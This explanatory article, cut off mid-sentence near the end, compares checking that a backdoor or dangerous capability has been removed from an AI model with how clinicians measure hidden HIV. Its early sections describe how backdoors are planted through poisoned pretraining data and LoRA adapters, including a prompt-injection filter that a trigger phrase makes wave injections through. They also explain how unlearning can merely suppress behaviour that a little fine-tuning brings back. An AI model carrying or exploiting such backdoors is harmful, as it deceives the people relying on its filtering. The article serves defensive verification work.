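# How to verify that a backdoor or dangerous capability has been removed from an AI model

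## Why a behaviour that has disappeared may still be there

Developers sometimes need to remove something from a trained AI model, such as a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted or knowledge that would help somebody make a weapon. Verifying the removal is hard because a model that still has the behaviour or knowledge can answer every question a tester thinks of in the same way as a model that has lost it.

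Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, describe such a case. They trained a small language model to reply with a malicious computer command when a request contained a certain phrase, then repaired it by editing out the part that reacted most strongly to the phrase. The repaired model did not produce the command on any of 1,000 requests written to trigger it. After one training pass over five examples of the bad behaviour, it produced the command again. The original model, which had never had the behaviour, did not produce the command after the same training.

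HIV medicine is a useful comparison because drugs can suppress the virus below the level standard tests detect, yet it returns in nearly every patient who stops taking them. Clinicians have had decades to work out how much they can conclude from a negative test and how to look for a relapse deliberately without harming patients.

### Weights, activations and adapters

A language model is a long series of matrices of numbers called weights. To process a text, a computer turns it into lists of numbers and passes them through the matrices layer by layer. The intermediate results are called activations, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). The weights are the same for every request, but the activations are computed anew for each text. A behaviour can therefore be stored in the weights and have little effect on the activations until the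 model processes a text that triggers it.

Training determines a model's weights. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and gradually adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset for a narrower purpose, such as making the model refuse harmful requests or sort a company's email.

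Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, and each new version takes as much storage as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way round this, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For an original weight matrix W₀, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. With a rank of 8 (B has 8 columns, A has 8 rows) the addition takes only 16,000. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the file for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Such a file is called an adapter. People share adapters on public hubs, and a user can merge one into the base model by plain addition.

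Adapters make one part of a verifier's job easier, since the base model is still available for comparison. When Fu and Gao set the matrix B to zero in their poisoned adapters, the planted behaviour vanished, so all of it must have been in the adapter. But setting B to zero also removes whatever the user downloaded the adapter for, which is why people try subtler repairs.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

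A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so a standard evaluation can miss the backdoor.

A backdoor can enter a model through its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents made of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then random gibberish. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Someone who checked the data by reading ten thousand random documents would almost certainly see none of them.

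A backdoor can also come from a third-party adapter. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) points out that many users take adapters from others instead of training their own, so the adapter itself often needs vetting. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) put a backdoor in an adapter that turns a small model into a prompt filter. The filter labels incoming prompts as benign or as "injections", meaning attempts to smuggle instructions into an AI application. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546. Each was an injection labelled "benign" that began with a reference to an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". On ordinary test prompts, the poisoned adapter and an unpoisoned one both scored 95.7%. When injections began with the reference, the poisoned adapter labelled all of them benign.

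Someone who downloads such an adapter can inspect its weights and try any input on it, but has neither the training data nor any idea what the trigger is. Attackers can also edit weights directly or upload bad data to a commercial fine-tuning service (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*).

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears. In Lelle's test, it is the share of 60 injections, each with the trigger attached, that the filter classifies as benign. The unpoisoned adapter scored 1.7%, or one prompt in 60, because filters make mistakes, so a clean model need not score zero. Lelle also counted an unreadable answer as a success for the attacker, which is sensible for a security filter, but another tester might not do the same. An attack success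 rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which triggers, prompts and counting rule were used.

The triggers are the worst of these. Lelle's backdoor fired on almost any RFC reference, though seldom on similar citations of other standards. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted to make a model switch from English to German were much more exact and mostly did not fire on similar-looking strings. A trigger need not be a fixed string. Li, Liu and their co-authors describe triggers that consist of a theme, a long template or a cue in another language, and prefer to think of a trigger as a conditional pattern. A tester who knows one phrase that works cannot infer from it how wide a range of other inputs would also work.

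### How a dangerous capability differs

A model usually picks up a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, without anyone planting it. It learns the capability in pretraining from a great many documents, most of them harmless on their own. The capability is broad and needs no trigger.

A dangerous capability is easier to test for than a backdoor because it needs no trigger. Testing for a backdoor mostly means searching for an input that might activate it, and a clean result covers only the inputs tried. Unless the model refuses, it will display a capability in response to any suitable question, so a decent set of questions will quickly show whether it does.

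The breadth is a problem because it leaves no clear boundary between what to remove and what to keep. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model which has lost particular chemical synthesis routes may work them out again by combining the harmless chemistry it kept. A verifier can test whether a fact has been removed by asking for it, but for a capability they must consider everything from which the model could rebuild it.

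When a behaviour comes from a poisoned adapter, verifiers can compare the model with its base model, which never had the behaviour. There is no such baseline for a behaviour learned in pretraining, and making one means pretraining again without the relevant text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion weights, but few verifiers could afford it for a large commercial model.

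The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it, so that publishing the test would not itself help an attacker. The team also tested a removal method on Zephyr-7B, an open model. Its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the model also lost a good deal of introductory virology and computer security, which again shows the lack of a clear boundary between dangerous and harmless knowledge.

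A WMDP score can overstate or understate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model can score far above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing the subject. Understating matters more here, because a model that scores near 25% may still have the right answers in its weights even though it is not producing them.

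### Unlearning, and what it may leave behind

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability. There are many methods, and one of the simplest illustrates the difficulty.

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model continues "The World Health Organization was founded in" with "1948" at a probability of 0.9. The loss is about 0.1. If the probability were 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. To unlearn the date, one can run training backwards on that sentence and push its loss up. Nothing stops the loss from rising for ever, though, and a model can always raise it further by getting worse at language in general. *Gradient ascent*, as this reversed training is called, therefore puts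 at risk the knowledge that the developer wants to keep, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes. The remedy is a second term. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the combined loss as

Loss = −Loss(forget) + α × Loss(retain)

where the "forget" text is the unwanted material, the "retain" text is a sample of everything else, and α sets how much the second counts. Say α is 1 and the model starts with a loss of 0.1 on both texts, so the total is 0. If training drives the probability of "1948" down to 0.01 and leaves the retain text alone, the total falls to −4.5. By this measure the unlearning has gone very well.

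Researchers use the same method on backdoors. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues) trains a copy of a backdoored model to disagree with the original on inputs that look poisoned, while a second loss term keeps the copy accurate on clean inputs. It evaluates the result by attack success rate and clean accuracy.

Every quantity in this recipe is calculated from the model's outputs, so the formula does not test whether the date is still stored in the weights. Training could remove the association between the organisation and 1948, or it could leave the association intact and add a small adjustment late in the network that lowers the probability of "1948" whenever this subject comes up. Both solutions give a probability of 0.01 and the same total loss. The late adjustment is probably the smaller change, and the retain term may even favour it, because the weights that hold the date also help to hold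 other things.

Experiments support this suspicion. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning mostly adds a minimal transformation, which they named a "wrapper", on top of an ability the model already has, rather than deleting that ability or strengthening another in its place. In their counting task, a wrapper can arise when a model that counts the letter *a* in a string is fine-tuned to count *b* on strings that always contain three more *b*s than *a*s. The model can get every training answer right by counting *a*s as before and adding three. In models with wrappers, the team could often restore the old ability by deleting a few weights or neurons, and a few steps of further training on the original kind of data also revived it.

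These were toy models: networks compiled from short programs, others that learned artificial grammars, and, as a more realistic check, language models trained on simple children's stories. The fine-tuning also used small adjustments, which makes small changes to the model more likely. The wrapper finding therefore makes it unsafe to assume that a behaviour has been erased, but it does not show what happens when a method designed to erase the behaviour is used on a large model.

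Later papers on unlearning also suggest that knowledge can survive it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes most gradient-based methods as "behavioral suppression", which changes the outputs but may leave the knowledge in place. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) cites evidence that unlearning by fine-tuning disables a shared mechanism for retrieving facts but leaves the individual facts intact. If so, retraining on a handful of them could restore access to the rest. *SoK* (2026) attributes part of the problem to evaluation, because researchers who check only the model's current performance will often end up with shallow unlearning that a recovery attack can undo.

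Such a behaviour is *suppressed*. The model no longer shows it, but restoring it takes less training than teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. The five examples in Fu and Gao's experiment revealed this head start.

### Who needs the answer

How much it matters that a behaviour is suppressed rather than removed depends on who will have access to the model's weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers can send only text, suppression may hold up against ordinary use, though clever prompts can still get past it. Suppression is less reliable when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can fine-tune a downloaded copy and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed earlier attempts to make open models resist tampering and report that attackers could consistently undo these protections within several hundred fine-tuning steps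 or fewer.

People who buy a third-party model or use a free adapter often fine-tune the model on their own data. Jain and colleagues warn that training on a superficially unrelated task can accidentally strip a safety wrapper, so a repair that worked when they got the model may fail the first time they fine-tune it.

The tests an outside evaluator can run to check a claim of removal depend on their access to the model. Through a chat window alone, they can measure only its behaviour. To retrain a copy and see what behaviour returns, they need the weights, or at least a service that will fine-tune the model on request.

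Some policymakers and researchers have hoped that unlearning could make a general-purpose model safe without giving it up. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) documents this hope and is sceptical of it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) counted unlearning among the ways to remove hazardous capabilities. It said that the unwanted behaviour should ideally stay absent under attempts to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, and after small amounts of fine-tuning. Unlearning methods often fail to achieve this robustly, according to the report.

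## How clinicians measure hidden HIV and test a cure

HIV mainly infects CD4 T cells, a type of white blood cell. The virus copies its genes into DNA and inserts that DNA into one of the cell's chromosomes, where it becomes a *provirus*. In most newly infected cells the provirus is active, and the cell produces virus and dies about a day later. A small proportion of infected cells instead enter a resting state and their provirus becomes inactive, which is called latency. The immune system has little or nothing to recognise in a latently infected cell. Antiretroviral drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying, so they have no effect on an inactive provirus.

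These cells make up the latent reservoir. Schiffer, Mudd and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and limitations of the passenger hypothesis for HIV reservoir persistence*, estimate that it contains between 1 million and 100 million cells in most people on treatment. Each cell reactivates only about once in 14 years, but a million cells produce about 200 reactivations a day, and one successful reactivation can restart the infection. The virus therefore usually returns within one to four weeks of the last dose. Waiting for the reservoir to die out does not work. Cummins, Rizza and colleagues (2017), in *Extensive virologic and immunologic characterization in an HIV-infected individual*, give its half-life as about 44 months, which means that clearing it would take more than 60 years of treatment. Schiffer and colleagues cite newer evidence that the decline stops after about seven years.

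The routine blood test, the viral load test, counts viral RNA in plasma and can typically detect as few as 20 to 50 copies per millilitre. It measures what the reservoir is producing at that moment, which is close to nothing during treatment. To measure the reservoir itself, laboratories have to look inside cells. They have three main methods, and the results can differ several hundredfold.

### Three assays and their errors

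The simplest assay counts all HIV DNA using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA repeatedly until there is enough to measure. Latently infected cells usually carry a single provirus, so the number of HIV copies is close to the number of infected cells. But between 90% and 98% of these proviruses have deletions or other errors that leave them unable to produce working virus, and the assay still counts them if the chosen stretch has survived. It therefore overstates the dangerous part of the reservoir by a factor of 10 to 50.

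The *quantitative viral outgrowth assay* counts only virus that will grow. Technicians divide CD4 T cells among the wells of a culture plate, stimulate them strongly to wake any provirus, and check each well for viral protein about two weeks later. Cummins and colleagues did this with blood from a man with HIV who was about to have a stem cell transplant for leukaemia. They filled seven wells with 5 million cells each, and two wells produced virus. A positive well may contain more than one infected cell, so the calculation uses the negative wells. If infected cells occur at random with a frequency of f per million, a well of 5 million cells contains none with probability e^(−5f). Five of the seven wells were negative, so

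e^(−5f) = 5/7, which gives f ≈ 0.067 per million.

After the transplant, the team tested 85 million cells in 17 wells, and none produced virus. They reported a frequency below 0.0121 per million, the figure one positive well would have given. But the true frequency could have been higher. At 0.035 per million, nearly three times the reported limit, all 17 wells would still be negative about one time in twenty.

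The outgrowth assay gives a minimum estimate of the number of working proviruses, because the calculation assumes that all of those in the wells reactivate and most do not. According to Schiffer and colleagues, one round of stimulation misses 90% to 99% of working proviruses, and some respond only after many rounds.

The *intact proviral DNA assay* (IPDA) is a compromise between the two. It spreads DNA among many droplets and tests each droplet with two probes, which are short strands of DNA that bind to a matching sequence. (They are unrelated to the probes that researchers train on a model's activations.) One probe matches a site called the packaging signal, and the other matches a site in the gene for the virus's outer envelope. Most defective proviruses lack at least one of these sites, so a provirus that reacts with both probes counts as intact.

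Gaebler, Falcinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Sequence Evaluation and Comparative Analysis of Novel Assays*, checked this rule by sequencing whole proviruses. Of 625 that were positive at both sites, only 320 (51%) were intact. The share ranged from none of 11 proviruses in one participant to 42 of 46 in another. In 7 of the 39 participants, one of the IPDA's probes gave no signal, usually because that person's virus had mutations where the probe should bind. Across the group, the median count per million CD4 T cells was 387 for total HIV DNA, 65 for the IPDA and 0.60 for outgrowth.

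Misclassification does most harm when a treatment works well. Reeves, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of misclassified defective proviruses on HIV reservoir measurements*, estimate that about 5% of defective proviruses pass as intact, so

observed intact = true intact + 0.05 × defective.

For a patient with 100 intact and 900 defective proviruses per million cells, the assay would give a reading of 145. If a therapy destroyed 99 of the intact proviruses and none of the defective ones, the reading would fall to 46. That is only about a threefold drop, although the number of intact proviruses fell 100-fold.

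Even a perfect assay would have a sampling problem, because most latently infected cells are in lymphatic tissue and most tests use blood. Schiffer and colleagues estimate that even a procedure that collects white cells from a large volume of blood captures less than a millionth of the HIV DNA in the body.

### When a sensitive test finds traces

When hardly any virus is left, contamination or background noise can produce as many positive signals as the virus does. The best-known dispute over such signals concerns Timothy Ray Brown, the "Berlin patient", the first person known to be cured of HIV. Brown had leukaemia and received stem cells from a donor with two copies of a mutation that disables CCR5, a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter cells.

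Several laboratories later examined Brown's blood and tissues (Yukl and colleagues, *Challenges in Detecting HIV Persistence during Potentially Curative Interventions*, 2013). Two laboratories detected HIV RNA in plasma and one detected HIV DNA in rectal tissue, all at very low levels. Tests on blood cells, spinal fluid and a lymph node found nothing, and no laboratory could grow virus from Brown's cells. The traces in plasma and gut were too faint to sequence, so the researchers could not tell whether they were remnants of the old infection or false positives. Brown stayed off HIV drugs and had been free of the virus for more than 13 years when he died in September 2020 (aidsmap, *Two more people cured of HIV after stem cell transplants*, 2026).

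Similar traces have turned up in later patients. The review *Emerging CCR5-Based Therapeutic Potential of JAK/STAT Inhibitors* mentions sporadic HIV DNA in the "Düsseldorf patient", who had been in remission for four years without treatment. The magazine POZ reports traces in gut tissue from the "Oslo patient". No one found virus that could replicate in either case. It makes more sense to test whether a patient's signal is stronger than the signal the same assay gives on samples from people who never had HIV than to treat any trace as failure. The stricter rule would have counted both men, and Brown, as uncured.

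### Stopping the drugs on purpose

Because no assay can show for certain whether someone is cured, researchers use treatment interruption, in which participants stop their drugs under supervision and clinicians watch for the virus to rebound. Lau, Cromer and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Statistical Power and Risk in HIV Cure Clinical Trial Design*, call this the gold standard for judging a possible cure. Without an experimental therapy, rebound typically comes after two or three weeks, so a longer delay suggests that the therapy had an effect.

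A drop in measured HIV DNA does not always delay the virus's return after treatment stops. Scheck, Miller and colleagues (2026) gave trial participants the immune drug N-803, some with antibodies against HIV. Intact HIV DNA fell by a median of 38% after five doses, but was back at its starting level ten weeks after the last dose. Of 19 participants who received both treatments and then stopped their usual HIV drugs, only one still had fewer than 200 copies of the virus per millilitre at week eight.

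Every treatment interruption needs a rule for when to restart. In *Enhancing broadly neutralising antibody suppression of HIV by immune modulation and vaccination*, Nel and Frater (2024) found trials that restarted treatment after a single reading above 1,000 copies and others that waited for one above 500,000. A consensus meeting recommended restarting if the viral load stays above 1,000 for more than four weeks, if any reading exceeds 100,000, or if the CD4 count drops below 350 cells per microlitre. Restarting later gives the virus more time to damage the immune system, infect partners and refill the reservoir, but restarting early may not give some people's immune systems enough time to bring the virus back under control.

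*RHIVIERA-01* (Goujard, Romero-Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 16 people with HIV stopped treatment. All had started treatment soon after infection and had a genotype previously found in people who kept HIV under control after stopping. Clinics tested them weekly for eight weeks and then every two weeks, and restarted treatment after two consecutive readings above 10,000 copies or a low CD4 count. The virus passed 50 copies after a median of 23 days. Fourteen people restarted before week 24, half of them without having met the criteria. One participant still had fewer than 50 copies at week 24 and has now gone more than 30 months without drugs.

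None of the 16 had received an experimental therapy. If they had, researchers might well have credited the therapy for that one long remission. This is why interruption trials need a control group.

They also carry risks that no design removes entirely. Lau and colleagues modelled a five-week trial with weekly tests, in which participants restart treatment at the next visit after their virus passes 50 copies. They estimated two HIV transmissions per 1,000 participants through heterosexual intercourse, and nearly 20 times as many through receptive anal intercourse. In longer trials, some participants have passed HIV to their partners, and one died of a heart attack.

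### Patients whose virus came back

The "Boston patients" were two men with lymphoma who received stem cell transplants and kept taking their HIV drugs throughout. *Real-Time Predictions of Reservoir Size and Rebound Time* (Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs what doctors knew at each stage. Some years after the transplants, less than 0.001% of the cells in the men's blood were their own, and outgrowth assays on 150 million and 160 million CD4 T cells found no virus. Both men then stopped taking the HIV drugs.

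In June 2013 researchers announced that the two men had gone 8 and 15 weeks without rebound, and many people believed they were cured. In December the researchers reported that the virus had returned in both, after 84 and 225 days. Cummins and colleagues give 219 days for the second man. In the first man, the virus rose from 900 to 130,000 copies per millilitre in four days. In the second, a test on day 211 detected no virus, but the next, on day 225, detected 1.9 million copies.

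The donors' cells had working CCR5, so HIV could infect them. Hill and colleagues estimate that only about eight of the first man's original infected cells survived the transplant, but that some 11,000 donor cells may have become infected while it was taking hold. The second figure is very uncertain, ranging from 0 to 110,000. If it is roughly right, the transplant destroyed almost all of the old reservoir, but a new one formed in the donor cells, whose presence looked like a sign of success.

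Cummins and colleagues tested their leukaemia patient even more thoroughly. He had his transplant in October 2013 and stopped HIV treatment on 1 December 2015. By then an earlier colon biopsy and nearly every assay of his blood had been negative, except for a sensitive PCR test 436 days after the transplant, which found 2.7 copies of one HIV gene per million cells. About 100 days after he stopped treatment, an outgrowth assay on more than 400 million cells found no virus. On day 288 without treatment he had 60 copies of the virus per millilitre, and five days later he had 1,640. The returning virus was clearly different from any the team had found in his blood before the transplant, so it probably came from cells they had never sampled.

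Doctors began treating the "Mississippi baby", who did not have a transplant, about 30 hours after birth, but treatment lapsed at around 18 months of age (Kalidasan and Theva Das, 2020, *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*). At 24 months, tests detected no virus in the plasma, and none grew from the child's resting CD4 T cells. The virus rebounded after 27 months without drugs, as doctors reported in July 2014. Its envelope gene was 98.6% similar to that of the mother's virus, which suggests that the rebound came from the original infection and not a new one.

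### The newest remissions

In July 2026, doctors at a conference in Rio de Janeiro presented two more apparent cures after stem cell transplants. They will be the 12th and 13th by aidsmap's count if they last.

One is the "Kansas City patient", since identified as Zach Fowle in *This Kansas City man is helping advance HIV research* (Ruiz and Kraske, 2026). He received cells without working CCR5 in October 2020, and more from the same donor four months later. He stopped HIV treatment in February 2025. Seventeen months later, his blood still had no detectable virus or intact proviral DNA. But doctors had not yet taken tissue biopsies, and he still had antibodies and T cells that responded to HIV. His physician, Wissam El Atrouni, suggested that leftover viral protein could explain those responses. The Mississippi baby had gone longer than that without rebound, but Fowle's new cells should be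 much harder for most strains of HIV to infect.

The other, the "Essen patient", had gone about 14 months without HIV treatment. One of his HIV drugs had also been suppressing hepatitis B, which reactivated 25 days after he stopped, while doctors were watching for HIV to return.

Interrupting HIV treatment can also give different results in the same person. In the "Chicago patient", the virus rebounded after a first interruption, but the patient was still in remission ten months into a second (aidsmap, 2025). In the Oslo patient, donor cells had fully replaced his own, even in the gut's lymphatic tissue. Earlier reports of cures did not include a check for this, according to AABB's *‘Oslo Patient’ Shows Long-term HIV Remission Following Stem Cell Transplant* (2026).

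### How much a negative test is worth

Hill and colleagues worked out how much confidence a negative assay and a period without rebound should give. They used Bayesian updating, which starts with the probability of each possible reservoir size and revises it as evidence comes in. Let q be the fraction of the original reservoir that remains, P(q) its probability given the laboratory tests, and S(t | q) the share of patients with that q who would still be free of virus after t days. For a patient who has reached day t without rebound,

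revised probability of q ∝ S(t | q) × P(q).

A long remission is unlikely if a large reservoir remains, so a large reservoir becomes less probable with each day of remission. The values of S come from a simulation in which each latent cell may die, divide or reactivate at random, and each reactivated cell may start a spreading infection. The rates of these events come from earlier studies of patients.

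The main example is a patient who began with one infected cell per million and has just had a negative outgrowth assay on 100 million cells. If the reservoir were unchanged, the assay should have found about 100 infected cells. Finding none suggests a reduction of about 145-fold, with a 95% range of 24 to 2,600. But most patients may need a reduction of more than 10,000-fold to be cured, so this patient's chance of a cure is about 1%.

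Time without rebound raises the estimate, but leaves it very imprecise:

| Time off drugs | Estimated reduction if there has been no rebound (95% range) | Estimated reduction if rebound comes at this point (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 500-fold (110 to 7,900) | 250-fold (70 to 1,200) |
| 2 years | 3,500-fold (250 to 50,000) | 1,300-fold (500 to 7,900) |

The chance of a cure rises slowly too. If F(t) is the share of such patients who are still free of virus at time t, the chance that one of them is cured is

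F(∞) / F(t).

If 1,000 patients have the same negative assay result and 10 of them will never rebound, each patient starts with a 1% chance of being one of the 10. As others rebound, that chance rises for the patients who remain. It reaches 50% after four years, when about 20 are left, and 90% after more than ten years, when about 11 are left. Testing a billion cells instead of 100 million would shorten these waits by only about a year.

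By the same method, the Boston patients had about a 2% chance of a cure on the day they stopped treatment, and even odds of rebound within about nine weeks. When the hopeful news came out in June 2013, their chances of a cure were still only 3% and 6%. Hill and colleagues calculated these figures after both men had rebounded, so they don't count as a successful forecast, but the negative assays had never justified much optimism.

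The exact figures depend on how often the virus successfully reactivates from the reservoir, which is disputed. Hill and colleagues assume that a full reservoir produces about four successful reactivations a day. Pinkevych and colleagues estimate 0.17 a day, and at that rate a reduction of less than tenfold could delay rebound for several months. The calculation also assumes that blood is representative of tissue and leaves out the rare people whose immune systems control the virus without drugs.

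Chance affects the date of rebound so much that researchers can learn little about a therapy from a few patients. Hill and colleagues conclude that researchers will probably need 40 to 150 patients to estimate reliably how much a therapy shrinks the reservoir. Lau and colleagues found that a trial comparing a therapy with a control group needs 120 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% drop in the rate of reactivation. With 13 participants, the therapy would have to cut the rate by 70% to 80% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the drop.

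Lau and colleagues found that testing weekly for five weeks gives such a trial almost the same statistical power as continuous monitoring with no time limit. Five weeks can therefore be enough to show that a therapy has some effect on average, but showing that a particular patient is cured may take more than ten years.

Frequent testing also matters for safety. Hill and colleagues calculated that a rebound can refill the reservoir almost completely before anyone notices, unless the clinic tests at least every two weeks with the most sensitive assays. Interrupting therapy can therefore undo the treatment being tested.

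### Where the comparison with AI models holds

A viral load test of a patient on treatment and a behavioural test of a repaired model have the same weakness. Both miss a virus, backdoor or capability that is present but inactive during the test. In both fields, a negative result supports an upper limit on how much remains, which depends on how much the tester sampled and how often the test misses what is there.

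Tests of AI models can also err in much the same ways as the HIV assays. A search inside a model may find remnants of a behaviour that no longer do anything, much as PCR counts defective proviruses. An attempt to provoke the behaviour may fail even though the behaviour is intact, much as an outgrowth assay fails to activate most intact proviruses. Using both kinds of test helps only if the verifier knows roughly how often each one is wrong.

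Verifiers also need a reference model that never had the problem. Samples from uninfected people show how much signal an assay gives when there is no virus, and a reference model provides the same baseline for a removal test. For example, a repaired version of Lelle's filter would only have to do as well as the unpoisoned one.

In both fields, the most informative test is to try to provoke a relapse. Fu and Gao's repaired model relapsed only when they retrained it. Similarly, the Boston patients passed every assay but relapsed after they stopped taking their drugs. The Essen patient's hepatitis is a reason to look for other behaviours during such a test, since the repair may have been suppressing those too.

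### Where it fails

A verifier can copy a model, retrain the copy until the behaviour returns, delete it, and start again from the original with different data or more training. As long as the copy stays secure, this harms no one and leaves the original unchanged. Doctors can interrupt a patient's treatment only occasionally, and each rebound may refill the reservoir. Verifiers can therefore get far better evidence about one model than doctors can about one patient. But 150 relapse tests on copies of one model are not equivalent to tests on 150 patients, because they only show how that model responds. A claim about the removal method would need tests on many different models.

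A model also does not relapse just because time passes. Latent cells reactivate at random, so each month without rebound is evidence about the reservoir. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a year in storage provides no evidence. The behaviour can return only if the inputs or the weights change, so a long period of clean use counts only to the extent that it included inputs that could have triggered the behaviour. Hill and colleagues' timetable therefore has no direct equivalent for models, although the same Bayesian reasoning applies to the results of relapse tests.

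A verifier with the weights also has more access than a clinician, who sees only a tiny sample of a patient's cells. The verifier can examine any part of the model but has to know what to look for. HIV researchers know the virus's genome well enough to design probes for it, and even so the IPDA failed in 7 of 39 people because of small mutations. Someone checking a downloaded adapter for a backdoor starts without that kind of knowledge.

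Finally, an adversary may have designed a backdoor to evade detection. HIV did not evolve to defeat laboratory assays, so an assay's error rate in one group of patients is a reasonable guide to its error rate in the next. Someone building a backdoor can read about the standard tests, try them and keep a version that passes. If a test misses 5% of the backdoors that researchers plant for practice, it may miss far more of those designed to evade it.

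## Stating what "removed" means and choosing a model to compare with

A developer who reports that a backdoor or capability is gone could mean several different things, and a test that supports one of them may have no bearing on another. A verifier should therefore write the claim down before running any tests. The possible claims run roughly from weak to strong:

| Claim | What the developer asserts | What would refute it |
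|---|---|---|
| Silent when tested | The behaviour did not appear on a stated set of inputs | A repeat of the test in which it appears |
| Silent always | No input brings it out | One input that does |
| No head start | Restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a reference model | A faster return than in the reference model |
| No information | The weights hold nothing about it | Any way of reading it from the weights better than chance |
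| Same as retrained | Unlearning gives the same range of models as training again without the data | A statistical difference between the two |

The order is only approximate. Deeb and Roger note that some methods are designed to make a model hard to fine-tune, so a model that still contains the information might relearn it no faster than one that never had it. The "same as retrained" standard covers only the data left out of retraining, and a developer may not have found all the data that taught the behaviour.

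### What silence leaves open

A model can meet the "silent always" standard and still contain everything it knew. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Forgetting by Rewriting* with a simple construction. They start with any model whose outputs are clean, add all the features that the original model computed to one of its hidden layers, and connect those features to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay the same on every input, so no score based on outputs can distinguish the two versions, but someone who has the weights can still read the old features. A cruder example is an image classifier from which a developer has deleted the output for one class. It never names that class again, but its hidden layers have not changed.

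Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, describe a system that keeps the old model on purpose. The server holds both the original and an unlearned copy. The original drafts each answer, and the system calculates for every token

gap = ln(probability in the original) − ln(probability in the copy).

If the original gives "1948" a probability of 0.9 and the copy gives it 0.01, the gap is 4.5. When the average gap over an answer exceeds a threshold, the system discards the draft and generates another with the rejected content words blocked. On a standard unlearning benchmark, the answers about deleted material came close to those of a retrained model. That may be enough for customers who see only the answers, but anyone who stole the server's files would have the original model.

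Testing can't show that a backdoor stays inactive on every input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 proof that an attacker can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that nobody could detect without breaking standard cryptography.

### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger give the "no information" claim an exact form. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine that a coin toss had settled the year, that every text about the organisation reported the result, and that a developer trained a model on those texts and then unlearned the date. The unlearned weights should not depend on how the coin landed. In symbols,

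I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the weights after training, and U is the unlearning procedure. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another.

A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is zero if the best possible guess of the year from the unlearned weights is right only half the time, and one bit if that guess is always right. An attack that recovers the year 90% of the time shows that the weights hold at least 0.53 bits. An attack that does no better than chance is much weaker evidence that the weights hold no information about the year, because a better attack might succeed.

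Nobody can rerun pretraining with a different history for every fact, so Deeb and Roger estimate the information by retraining the model on other facts and testing which of the supposedly removed ones it recovers. Their definition also covers only answers that are practically impossible to guess. For example, a model with a rough idea of modern history can rule out 1648 without remembering anything about this organisation. The definition seems hard to apply to a skill, such as finding flaws in software, because a skill has no single answer that could have been different.

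Related text can also reveal what was removed, as when an article about the organisation's fiftieth anniversary in 1998 gives away its founding year. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) notes that language models can reproduce a memorised passage even after developers remove its source document, because overlapping text remains elsewhere. The paper instead defines forgetting for a whole domain. The developer edits the training data until a statistical test can easily distinguish it from the unwanted domain but can hardly distinguish it from the material worth keeping. This is closer to what people want when they ask for a dangerous capability to be removed, but the results so far are for simple mathematical distributions such as the Gaussian and the Poisson, not for text.

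### The same result as retraining

Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give two different models. A claim to match retraining must therefore compare probabilities. The usual standard is (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, set out as follows. For every set T of possible models,

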